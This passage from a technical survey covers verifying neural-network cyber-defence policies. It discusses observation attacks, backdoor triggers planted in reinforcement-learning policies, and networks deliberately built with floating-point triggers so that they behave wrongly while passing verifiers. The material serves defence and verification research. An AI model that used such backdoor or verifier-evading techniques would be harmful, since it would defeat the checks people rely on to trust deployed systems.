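The opposite error is to leave an action out. A result "against every attacker" covers every combination of the listed actions, but no unlisted ones. Suppose a team rules out hiding and proves that no attacker can breach the host within ten steps with a probability above about 0.080. But an attacker with a foothold can also infect the backup image that the defender restores from. Each restore that would have cleaned the host now reinstalls the foothold, so f(k) = 0.1 + 0.9f(k−1), and the probability rises to 0.264.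 The original proof is still correct for its model. More computing power or more attacker strategies would not have revealed the problem, because none of those strategies would include the missing action.

For the same reason, a reader of a verification result should ask for the list of attacker actions before looking at the probability. A model of hosts and footholds can easily omit plausible attacks such as flooding the defender with false alerts, stealing its credentials or switching it off.

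### Attacks on what the policy observes

Hiding a foothold is an observation attack. The attacker changes what the policy receives, such as a log entry, a traffic count or a sensor reading, without changing the true state. A threat model for such attacks must specify which inputs the attacker can change, by how much and how often.

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) proved limits on the effect of an attacker who can disturb a system by a bounded amount at every step, indefinitely. They combined step-wise bounds on the neural network with control theory to find an invariant that holds despite the disturbance. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they certified robustness five times better than a traditional method did. They also designed an attack that found failures extensive random simulation had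 missed, because random noise is very unlikely to produce the one harmful sequence of disturbances that an attacker can search for.

Their guarantee keeps positions, speeds and control signals within limits. A defender's requirements are more often about events and their order. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) measures how changed observations affect such requirements. The attacker knows the policy's weights and the environment model, and can change one input by up to ε at every step to make a chosen event more likely.

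The method works as follows:

1. In each reachable state, feed the policy every observation that the attacker could produce there, and collect all the actions it gives.
2. Build an MDP in which the attacker picks one of those actions in each state.
3. Compute the highest probability of the event and compare it with the probability without an attack.

A policy is (ε, α)-robust for a property if no such attack changes the property's probability by more than α. In the host example, hiding the foothold changes the probability of a breach by 0.564 − 0.080 = 0.484, so the policy is robust only for an α of at least 0.484.

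The researchers trained neural network policies for several small tasks. They also tried a standard attack that uses the network's gradients to find a harmful change to the chosen input:

| Task and event | Changed input | Rise in probability, gradient attack | Rise in probability, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi drives around forever with a passenger | "Done" flag, by 1 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
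| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Fuel level, by 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Collision within 100 steps | Position of an obstacle, by 1 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Blackout of a power grid within 100 steps | Non-renewable power, by 1 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Stock trader goes bankrupt | Selling price, by 1 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

The paper lists the probabilities without an attack as 0.1 for the collision and 0.2 for the blackout, but the increases it reports imply about 0.01 and 0.02.

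A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. When the gradient attack could change all the stock trader's inputs at once, it did not raise the probability of bankruptcy, but the worst-case calculation found that changing the selling price alone could raise it by 0.81. The calculation also proved that changing the "done" flag by up to 1 could never make the taxi drive around forever without a passenger. Each worst-case check took between 2 and 65 seconds, but the models were small, and the method needs more memory than checking a single attack because it has to store all the attacker's options.

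Gross and colleagues then tried to repair the taxi policy by training it for 5,000 more episodes under attack on the "done" flag. That attack stopped working, but an attack on any of the other inputs now raised the probability of the same failure from 0 to 1. A team that retrains a policy to fix one weakness therefore has to verify it against the whole threat model again.

In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) compute how much the observation probabilities can change before a given policy falls below a required level of performance. Their analysis does not assume a particular attack.

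For the host, the policy begins to violate the bound of 0.1 when hiding succeeds in somewhere between 5% and 6% of attempts. An operator may find this threshold easier to use than a worst-case probability, because they can compare it with measurements of how often the sensors miss something.

Kraske and colleagues distinguish errors that stay the same over time, as with a worn sensor, from errors that can depend on everything that has happened so far, as with an attacker who picks the right moment to deceive the policy. The second kind includes the first as a special case, so a policy can never tolerate more of the second than of the first. Tolerance for the second kind is nevertheless easier to compute, since the time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, compared with up to exponentially for fixed errors. Their programs handled models with tens of thousands of states. The programs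 take the policy as a finite-state controller, a table with a limited number of memory settings, so someone would have to convert a neural network into that form first.

### Policies with planted triggers

An attacker may also compromise the policy before it is deployed. A policy with a planted trigger, or backdoor, behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its observations, then takes an action the attacker wants. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they almost never contain the pattern. *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Cardiff University, describes attackers who plant triggers by corrupting the training, tampering with a software component, or changing the weights of a finished network.

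Vyas tested several defences on simple video games. One collects observations from normal play, identifies the typical patterns of variation, and removes everything else from the policy's input. In Breakout, it neutralised a conspicuous white square used as a trigger after collecting about 21,000 observations. It failed against a trigger that looked like a missing brick, however many observations it collected, because that trigger resembled normal play.

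Two other defences, SHINE and BIRD, try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, they restored policies with an older kind of backdoor to scores of about 20, but policies with a backdoor that Vyas inserted directly into the weights still scored about −20. Vyas had more success with a detector that monitors the neural network's internal activity instead of its inputs. In a simple grid world, it distinguished situations containing the trigger from normal ones with a score of up to 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. None of these experiments involved a policy that defends a computer network, and Vyas leaves that test to future work.

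Exhaustive model checking can be done without knowing what the trigger looks like, because it queries the policy in every reachable state. If the trigger is one of those states, the policy's bad action becomes part of the chain. But whether anyone notices depends on how the attacker is modeled. Suppose the host's defender also observes the number of failed logins, and a trigger makes the defender ignore a foothold whenever that number is exactly seven. If the number is modeled as random and is seven in one step out of a thousand, the probability of a breach within ten steps rises only from 0.080 to 0.081. It rises to 0.564 if the attacker can choose the number.

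The checker misses a trigger that the model's variables cannot express. If the trigger is a certain file name and the model records only alerts and logins, no state contains it. Whoever queries the policy has to supply a value for the missing input and will probably choose a harmless one. The checker also misses a trigger that the variables can express but the model never reaches. The missing brick in Breakout cannot occur under the rules of the game, so it never appears in a faithful model of the game. For the checker to find it, the model also has to include the attacker's ability to alter the screen.

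Step-wise verification can help with triggers of this second kind, because it covers a whole range of inputs, whether or not they can occur in the model. A proof that the policy restores the host for every observation that includes an alert would rule out any trigger that suppresses the restore while the alert is visible, including one nobody has thought of. Such a proof requires a rule that states the correct action and a network small enough to check over all its inputs. It also covers only the weights the team analysed. Vyas demonstrated another backdoor that appears only after deployment, when an attacker flips bits of the network's weights in the computer's memory.

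## Whether the model matches the real network

A model checker's result about M carries over to the real network only if M includes everything that the network, its users and the attacker can do. The infected backup image in the previous section broke this containment condition because M left out something the attacker could do. More ordinary events, such as a lost restore command or a late alert, also break it if M omits them.

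### The containment condition

To apply the condition, a verifier has to match each real situation to a state of M. In the single-host model, for example, a vast number of different disk contents all match the state "clean". The guarantee carries over if four things are true:

1. Whenever an operator switches the defender on, the situation matches one of M's initial states.
2. The policy receives only observations that M allows in the matching state.
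3. After each action, the probabilities of the next state lie within the range that M allows, whatever happened earlier.
4. If an attacker really controls the server, the matching state has the label *breached*.

As with whiRL's over-approximations, M may contain more behaviour than the real network, but not less. But for requirements about what remains possible, such as "the operator can always shut the defender down", extra behaviour is dangerous too, because M might contain a route to a shutdown that the real network lacks.

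To support the four conditions, a team would have to measure how often the network is already compromised when the defender starts, and how often alerts are false, missing or late while people are working. It would also have to measure how often each command fails, how long each one takes, and how fast attackers advance. One recorded run that M rules out disproves containment. Runs that fit M make containment more plausible but can't prove it, because the next run may not fit.

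*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) followed an online meeting of 25 specialists from universities, companies and government about simulators for training network defenders. It divides the difference between a simulator and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap arises when simulated hosts, users and attackers behave differently from real ones. The modelling gap comes from the interface between the network and the policy, which includes how long a step lasts, what an action does and which signals the policy receives. A team could copy its network perfectly and still get the interface wrong, so Hicks and colleagues advise checking observations, actions and state changes against emulated or real systems.

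An ordinary MDP gives each transition a single probability, such as 0.1, and no real rate matches that number exactly, so the containment condition, taken literally, fails for almost every MDP. The practical question is how much an error in a transition probability changes the verification result.

### How much one wrong rate matters

In the single-host model, the attacker gains a foothold on a clean host with probability 0.1 per step. The policy keeps the probability of a breach within ten steps at 0.080, below the limit of 0.1. Suppose the real foothold rate is 0.2. The equation for the clean state becomes

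c(k) = 0.8 c(k−1) + 0.2 f(k−1)

while f(k) = 0.1 + 0.9 c(k−1) stays the same. Starting from c(0) = f(0) = 0, the probability of a breach is 0.020 after two steps, 0.068 after five and 0.145 after ten. The policy now violates the bound, although nobody has changed any of its weights. The highest foothold rate at which it still meets the bound is just under 0.13.

Other small differences between the model and the network can matter more:

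| Difference from the original model | Breach within ten steps |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.080 |
| One restore command in ten has no effect | 0.116 |
| The foothold rate is 0.2 | 0.145 |
| Alerts arrive one step late | 0.372 |

A late alert does so much damage because the policy monitors during the first step of every foothold, when the attacker has a 50% chance of a breach. Measuring how long alerts take is therefore more important than measuring the foothold rate.

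A team that doesn't know a rate exactly can give the model checker an interval. Suppose the foothold rate is between 0.05 and 0.2. At each step, the model checker uses the value in the interval that makes a breach most likely. A host with a foothold is always at least as close to a breach as a clean one, so that value is always 0.2, and the worst-case breach probability is again 0.145. The best case is 0.042. These limits also hold if the foothold rate changes from step to step within the interval.

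The abstractions described earlier also used intervals, but those came from merging states of a known model. Here the interval reflects uncertainty about the real network, so it needs to be supported by evidence. Suppose that in an exercise, a team observes 100 steps that began with a clean host, and attackers gain a foothold in ten of them. The best estimate of the foothold probability is 0.1, which would satisfy the bound. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.18, and at 0.18 the probability of a breach is about 0.13, which violates the bound. If the observed rate stayed at 0.1, the team would need roughly 600 observed steps before the whole interval fell below the critical value.

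A realistic model has many such rates. If it has 50 and the team wants to be 95% confident that all the intervals are right, each interval needs a confidence of 99.9%, which makes it wider. Each additional uncertain rate can also raise the worst case. If the chance that a restore fails is between 0.05 and 0.15 instead of exactly 0.1, the worst case in the example rises from 0.145 to 0.211. The intervals are also reliable only if future attackers resemble the ones in the exercise.

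Teams can collect such data on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network that runs the same software. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a platform that runs attacks on a twin, fits an MDP to the measurements, trains a policy on that MDP and tests the policy on the twin. Training needs the fitted model because an attack or a reconfiguration can take minutes on the twin but milliseconds in simulation. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) shows how the platform fits the model. Each step of the model represents one monitoring interval, for example 30 seconds, and a statistical method called expectation-maximization finds the parameters that best explain the recorded data.

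That method returns a single best value for each parameter, so someone still has to work out the intervals. The values also describe the twin, where programs simulate the users and attackers. To apply them to the real network, the team has to show that the twin resembles it in the ways that affect those values.

### Faults in published models

Verification requires a model with states, actions and transitions. Researchers already build such models to train defenders with reinforcement learning, so a verifier might reuse one. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) examined how well researchers build these models. They reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, and looked for 11 methodological pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8.

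Five of the pitfalls bear directly on a proof. The shares below count full and partial cases together:

| Fault | Share of papers | What it would do to a proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the MDP is unclear | 59.1% | Two verifiers could build different models from the same description and get different answers |
| The MDP breaks the Markov assumption or misrepresents the task | 34.9% | The model checker computes exact probabilities for the wrong process |
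| The model treats hidden information as visible | 60.6% | The proof covers a policy that knows more than the deployed one can |
| Deployment cannot meet the assumptions | 28.8% | The containment condition fails from the first day |
| The model ignores change over time | 54.5% | The proof may hold at first and later lapse |

Of the papers reviewed, 53.0% had the first fault only in part, leaving some of the MDP unclear, and 6.1% left it entirely unspecified. Only seven of the papers are about autonomous cyber defence, while 15 are about creating malicious samples that evade detection. McFadden and colleagues also left out systems with several learning agents. Their percentages therefore show that these faults are common in security research, but don't measure how common they are in models of defended networks.

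The Markov fault can be hard to notice because the model checker still returns an answer, with no warning. Suppose an attacker can infect the backup image, as in the previous section, but the state doesn't record the infection. The model must then use one success rate for all restores. An average over clean and infected images is too low before the infection and too high after it.

McFadden and colleagues also tested what happens when a deployment assumption fails. They trained defenders in MiniCAGE, a simplified simulator with 13 hosts, where damage lowers the score from a maximum of zero. In the original simulator, the defender moves before the attacker in every step. A defender trained with this order scored −17.2 on average, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. The score of a defender trained with the attacker moving first dropped much less when the order was switched, from −15.8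 to −21.0.

Actions on a real network don't happen in turns. A proof that assumes one order of actions doesn't cover the other, and the experiment suggests that the difference can be large. A verifier can address this by leaving the order unspecified in M, so that the model checker assumes the worst order at every step.

The researchers then changed the attacker. A defender trained against an attacker that heads straight for the critical server scored −19.0 against that attacker, but −104.1 against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way. Training against a mixture of the two worsened the first score to −40.2 and improved the second to −79.2.

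### A simulator that drops commands

A careful modeller could go wrong by trusting the documentation for CAGE 4, the benchmark that Rice and colleagues audited. In this simulator, restoring a host takes five steps, removing malicious software three, and analysing a host two. The documentation has an instruction for agents to wait until an action is finished, but no description of what happens if they don't.

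The simulator accepts a command for every agent at every step. If the agent is still busy, the simulator discards the new command without an error and records that the agent slept. The documented observation doesn't include a busy flag. The simulator also deducts one point from the team's reward for every restore command it receives, including those it discards, and the documented reward tables omit this penalty. The maintainers say that discarding commands is intended.

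The simulator requests commands even while an agent is busy, and it drops any command given during that time. Someone who wrote M from the documentation would probably assume that every command runs, or that the simulator requests one only when the agent is free. Suppose one agent protects two hosts and an attacker gains a foothold on both. The agent starts restoring one host and orders a restore of the other a step later. The simulator drops the second order, so the attacker keeps that host, whereas in the model written from the documentation the attacker loses both footholds. The formula G (alert → F handled) can be true in both cases, because *handled* records only that a restore was ordered.

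Because they are memoryless, the policies that COOL-MC checks can't keep count of how long their own actions take. The correct model therefore needs a counter for each agent's remaining work. A restore alone requires five counter values, so each additional agent multiplies the number of states by about five.

Rice and colleagues used a simple supervising program to measure how many commands get lost. The program reads the true state of the network and orders a restore when it finds an attacker. They combined it with KEEP and H-MARL, the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison. When the program sent its orders immediately, the simulator carried out 60.5% of them with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL. When the program waited until the agent was free, the simulator carried out about 99% with both.

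KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem on their own because their code reads the busy flag from inside the simulator. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, KEEP lost about 100 points per episode and H-MARL about 146. Almost all of the loss came from penalties for discarded restores, and H-MARL's executed actions did not change. Switching the check off would therefore have invalidated a proof about H-MARL's penalties, but not one about breaches.

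The audit also shows how much scores depend on the attacker's probabilities. Rice and colleagues wrote a second scripted attacker that has the same actions as the standard one but chooses them differently. For instance, it tries to exploit a newly scanned host 80% of the time instead of 50%, and it often returns to hosts it already controls. Against this attacker, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL's fell from −136 to −843.

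These are scores, not proofs. They combine lost work, unreachable services and restore penalties, so nobody can convert them into a probability of a breach. But a bound proved against the standard script would not cover the second script, even though both use the same actions.

Estimating rates from a simulator also requires checking that the runs differ. KEEP's copy of the evaluation script can run episodes in parallel, but with 12 parallel workers it produces at most 12 distinct episodes, however many the user requests. Treating 3,000 such runs as independent would make the estimate seem far more certain than it is. Rice and colleagues know of no published score from this parallel mode.

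### Moving defenders from simulators to networks

The most direct evidence on containment comes from training a defender in a simulator and then running it on something closer to a real network. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) did this on a network of 37 virtual machines with automated users and an automated attacker. The defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Over 134 two-hour episodes, the researchers added up the harm from successful attacks and from the disruption the defender caused.

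They compared two trained defenders with a fixed rule that responds to every alert, with a defender that does nothing, and with five people experienced in log analysis. One of the trained defenders had learned from perfect alerts. The other had learned with 1% false and 1% missed alerts. These are the average costs per episode when the automated users were active:

| Defender | Attacker on the fastest route | Exploring attacker |
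| --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Trained with imperfect alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

No automated defender did better than doing nothing against the attacker on the fastest route. That attacker reached few valuable machines, so shutting machines down did more harm than it prevented. The defender trained with imperfect alerts was the best automated one against the exploring attacker, but the two people who faced that attacker did about three times better.

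False alerts explain much of the cost. With nobody attacking, Nyberg and colleagues measured an average false alert rate of 1.7% per time step for each attack step their model tracks, and 3.3% when users were active. The system checked for alerts every 30 seconds, so a 3.3% rate means about eight false alerts per attack step in two hours, compared with two or three at the 1% rate used in training.

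The defender trained with perfect alerts did keep attackers out. When users were active, it had the lowest attack costs of the automated defenders, but disruption made its total cost high. A team that had verified only a bound on breaches might have chosen the defender with the highest overall cost.

Nyberg and colleagues also list what went wrong during the experiments. Several of the incidents would have broken the containment condition:

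- The model assumed that every command works, but some never ran, for example because a queue was full.
- The automated users switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers took this ability away.
- An early version of the blocking command also stopped the blocked machine from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what happened there.
- The machine where the attacker started had no monitoring software, by mistake. In the simulator, a defender could shut the attacker out completely. On the test network it could not.
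- One type of attack step never produced a recognised alert, so the defender missed 100% of these steps.

A fault in the automated attacker also affected the measurements. For several rounds it was not working properly, and the researchers thought the defenders were stopping it. They noticed only when they compared the results with those of the defender that does nothing. A foothold rate estimated from those rounds would have been far too low, and a proof based on it would have been far too favourable. After that, they began each day with an undefended run to confirm that the attacker worked.

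Other transfer results are mixed. Policies trained in CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE benchmarks, succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulated network, according to the original CybORG report, cited by Du and Kiekintveld. According to Hicks and colleagues, a British defence programme had some success moving a defender from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware, but the move took a lot of engineering.

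Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved attacking agents between simulators without retraining them. The agents performed just as well when the simulators were closely matched. In another case, agents that won 60.5% of the time in their original simulator won 45.2% of the time in the new one. These results might not hold for defenders, which must handle false alerts and users who need the machines.

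Du and Kiekintveld avoid the transfer by training their defender directly on the emulated network. This removes the mismatch between simulator and testbed, but the verifier then has no hand-written M. Their method learns a model of the network to plan ahead, but a verifier who wanted to use that model would have to show that it also meets the containment condition.

Emulated networks also run in real time, which limits how much data a team can collect. One of Du and Kiekintveld's episodes takes about eight minutes, so three days allow roughly 520 episodes. If the defender never failed, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.6%. Measuring single steps, such as how often a restore works, yields more data in the same time, and a model checker can then combine those rates into a probability for a whole run.

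None of these experiments used a production network, so they don't measure how much more performance a policy would lose when moved from an emulated network to a real one.

### Networks that change after the proof

Even a model that matches the real network on the day of the proof may not match it a year later. Organisations add machines, hire people and update software, and attackers change their methods.

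Adding a host changes the set of states, so a proof for a network of 13 hosts does not cover one with 14. In tests, the effect of such changes depends on how the policy represents the network. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of learned defender on networks not used in training, and all of them did worse. Nyberg and colleagues trained defenders that represent the network as a set of machines and relations instead of a fixed-length list. When the researchers randomly removed some of three particular machines, the costs did not change significantly.

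This test result is encouraging, but it is not a proof. To get a proof, a team can include the expected changes in M. For example, if three machines may each be present or absent, there are eight possible networks, and a verifier can check the policy on each. An unexpected machine would still require a new proof.

Adding automated users had a greater effect. In the experiment on 37 machines, against the attacker on the fastest route, it raised the costs of the trained defenders and the fixed rule by 80% to 109%. Against the exploring attacker, they rose by only 5% to 14%, possibly because that attacker already triggered many alerts on the users' machines.

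A software update can change how the same event appears in the logs. In an experiment in *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026), two agents detected attacks equally well until the format of the monitoring data changed. Their performance then diverged, and the researchers traced the loss to how the agents interpreted the data, not to their ability to recognise attacks. Such an update invalidates the verifier's mapping from network states to the policy's observations, even if the network and the policy stay the same.

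A model can also become inaccurate as physical equipment wears out. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that keeps changing a water treatment plant's network addresses to confuse attackers. A neural network predicts how each change would affect the plant, and a shield blocks any change predicted to push water levels or acidity out of the safe range. The plant stayed within that range in all 50 testbed runs under normal conditions, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. But the neural network learns from the plant's records, so if a pump wears out and moves less water than it did in those records, the shield could approve an unsafe change, at least until the next retraining.

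An interval can allow for gradual change. In the single-host model, suppose the foothold rate starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.005 a month as the software ages. The policy meets the bound for five months and violates it in the sixth, when the rate reaches 0.13. If the team knows roughly how fast the rate can rise, it can set an expiry date for the proof. A sudden change, such as the publication of a new attack tool, could invalidate the guarantee within a day, which is one reason to watch for departures from the model while the defender is running.

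Hammar proposes repeating the cycle of measuring, fitting, training and testing whenever the configuration or the software changes. This keeps the model closer to the network, but each round of training produces a new policy, so the cycle has to include verification too.

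## Whether the running system is the one that was verified

A team can specify the correct property, build an accurate model and still deploy something other than the policy it verified. To deploy the policy on a live network, engineers may convert it to another file format, compress it, move it to a different processor and connect it to software that turns its outputs into commands. Any of these steps can change which action the defender takes.

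### Rounding and the order of operations

A typical neural network policy computes a score for each action by adding up many products, then takes the action with the highest score. Most tools that analyse a network's weights treat these scores as exact sums of real numbers. Computers instead use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and round after every operation, so a score can depend on the order in which the computer adds the terms.

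Suppose a network computes these scores for a host with a foothold, using the standard 64-bit format:

- restore: 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3
- monitor: 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1

In exact arithmetic the scores are equal. On a computer, the order of addition decides which one is higher:

| Order of addition | Restore | Monitor | Chosen action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left to right | 0.6000000000000001 | 0.6 | Restore |
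| Right to left | 0.6 | 0.6000000000000001 | Monitor |

In the single-host model, monitoring every foothold instead of restoring it raises the probability of a breach within ten steps from 0.080 to 0.564.

Programmers rarely choose the order. It depends on the processor, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs the network processes at once). When many parts of a processor work in parallel, the order can vary from run to run.

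Two actions rarely score so close together that rounding changes which one is chosen, and a team can guard against this by requiring the correct action to outscore the others by more than the rounding error. But rounding errors can add up in a large network. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), they are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that existing verifiers produce.

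COOL-MC avoids part of the problem because the actions it records from the network already reflect rounding, but only the rounding of the machine that ran the check. If the defender will run on different hardware, the team can repeat the queries there and compare the actions state by state. One query per state isn't enough on hardware that doesn't always add numbers in the same order.

### Networks built to exploit the difference

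An attacker who supplies the network can make the difference as large as they like. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. Their simplest trigger is a neuron that computes

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 has no effect, and subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. In the 64-bit format the result is 1. The rest of the network uses this result as a switch. Other triggers detect the order of addition. One adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number, and then subtracts it. The result is 512 in that order, but 0 if the computer starts with the huge number, because rounding then removes each 1.

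The researchers added such triggers to a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 98.11% in normal environments and 0.11% in those that set off the trigger. One version, running on a graphics processor, got almost every image wrong when it received them one at a time but worked normally on batches of ten. A defender with the same kind of trigger could pass every test on batches of recorded alerts and then fail when it handles live alerts one by one.

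Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the altered networks, using 100 test images:

| What sets off the trigger | Configurations that detected it |
| --- | --- |
| Number format (32-bit or 64-bit) | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

None of the eight environments in the study triggered the hardest version. The paper argues that a verifier should detect it anyway, because hardly anyone can list every order a complex system might use.

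Deploying the network with a fixed number format and a fixed order of operations would help, provided the verifier matches both exactly. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. Running the verifier with more digits would not help, since it would only model the exact-arithmetic network more precisely. Szász and colleagues did not build a verifier that solves the problem, and they tested image classifiers, not policies.

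Two earlier attacks of this kind appeared in 2021. Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in numerical precision between the verifier and the deployed network, and Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors in the verifier's optimization software. In the 2025 tests, the Zombori attack still succeeded against three of the eight configurations on which it ran.

### Errors in the verifier

A verifier can also be wrong without any attacker. Such errors are hard to notice because there is usually no independent way to check a verifier's report that a property holds. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks that contain known violations, hidden so that standard searches miss them. Any tool that reports a proof for one of these networks has made a mistake. The benchmark exposed bugs in the established verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. *The 6th International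 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of it.

The 2026 competition, which α,β-CROWN won, gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that even checking a counterexample is difficult. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. The organisers now run each counterexample in a fixed version of the same software and require it to meet the input limits exactly. This makes the outcome reproducible, but a borderline case could still come out differently on another system.

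Many verifiers rely on general-purpose logic solvers, which have similar faults. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports errors in five solvers, including the widely used z3, and in three programs meant to check solvers' proofs.

### Proofs that a second program can check

Instead of trusting a large verifier, a team can require it to output a proof certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check. The small network from the section on large models shows how this works. It isolates a host when z is positive, and a violation is an input between 0 and 1 for both x and y that makes z zero or negative. In the case where x ≥ y, z equals 2y + 0.6, so a violation would have to satisfy two inequalities:

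- 2y + 0.6 ≤ 0
- −y ≤ 0

The certificate consists of the multipliers 1 and 2. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 0.6 ≤ 0, which is false, so this case contains no violation. The other case, x < y, needs its own multipliers, and the checker must confirm that the two cases cover every input.

Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, even if finding them took a long search. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking time grows in proportion to the size of the problem and the numbers in it. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier no longer matters.

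The checker has to be reliable too. Marabou's built-in checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a newer checker as the first neural network proof checker that has itself been proved correct. The size of the certificates is another difficulty. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls them "extremely large" and presents a way to shrink them that adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

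Certificates for closed-loop results are less developed. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) covers verifiers that replace a network with a simpler one. It proposes one proof that the simpler network has the property and another that it soundly represents the original. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* predicts that certificates for probabilistic guarantees will require checkers that formalise probability theory. For a small Markov chain with a time limit, the table of probabilities can serve as a certificate, because a checker can recompute each row from the one before. The checker would still need evidence that the chain records the network's real actions.

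A valid certificate can be for a different problem from the one the solver was given, as happened with one of the solvers that Philipp examined. A careful team therefore also checks the translation of the network and the property into the solver's language.

### Compression, retraining and fallback rules

Developers often compress a network by storing its weights with fewer digits. Suppose the score for restoring a host is 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68 and the score for monitoring it is 0.66, so the policy restores the host. If compression rounds each stored number to the nearest tenth, the scores become 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and 0.7, and the policy monitors the host instead. A team should therefore verify the network after compressing it. If a defender keeps learning after deployment, its weights change and the proof soon no longer applies to it.

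Other changes affect only the software around the network. For example, when the network selects an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the available action that comes first alphabetically. Suppose the network selects "isolate" for a foothold, but the model allows only "monitor" and "restore". COOL-MC substitutes "monitor", and the probability of a breach within ten steps is 0.564. If someone renames "monitor" to "watch", COOL-MC substitutes "restore", and the probability falls to 0.080. The deployed software might follow another rule, such as taking the available action with the highest score. The verification result applies to the deployed system only if its software uses the same rule as COOL-MC.

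### Tying a proof to an exact policy

A cryptographic hash can link a proof to one set of weights. The hash is a short string computed from the weights file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. The team stores the hash with the verification result, and the software that starts the defender recomputes it and loads the file only if the two hashes match.

The weights alone are not enough, because the same weights can produce different actions on different systems. ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, does not record enough about how a computer will carry out the calculation, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out. A useful record would therefore also identify:

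- the environment model and the formula
- the verifier and its version
- the number format, software libraries, processor and batch size
- the code that prepares observations, replaces unavailable actions and sends commands

Philipp attaches a similar document to each verified program. It lists everything a user still has to trust, including unproved assumptions and the code that reads input files. A tool compares the list of unproved assumptions with the code and reports any difference. But no outside party has yet signed these documents or tied them to the exact program file.

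A hash checked at start-up does not detect later changes, such as those made by Vyas's attack, which flips bits of the weights in memory. *TAO* (2025) describes a way to check afterwards whether a particular network produced a given output. If someone disputes the output, the procedure narrows the disagreement to a single operation, which takes little computation to recheck. It accepts small rounding differences, so it might not determine which of two nearly equal scores should have been higher.

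### Lessons from verified conventional software

Programmers have verified ordinary software for much longer than neural networks, and some of it has faced determined attempts to break it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. All three came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

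| Where the bug was | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The search for bugs lasted more than eight months and included a specific search for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to program correctly. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol errors. Verification therefore appears to have removed a serious class of faults, although three research prototypes are a small sample.

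The remaining bugs came from wrong assumptions. One server's code relied on a single network read always returning a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. A learned defender has similar connecting code, which turns logs into observations and actions into commands. If that code reads half a log entry and reports no alert, the policy receives the wrong observation, and a proof about the policy does not cover that error.

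The bugs in the tools were less visible. One tool reported that verification had succeeded when the proving program crashed, even for programs that were plainly wrong. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing whether the tools reject claims known to be false. They also disabled one system's protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not mention duplicates. A team with a learned defender can likewise test its own process by submitting a policy it knows to be bad.

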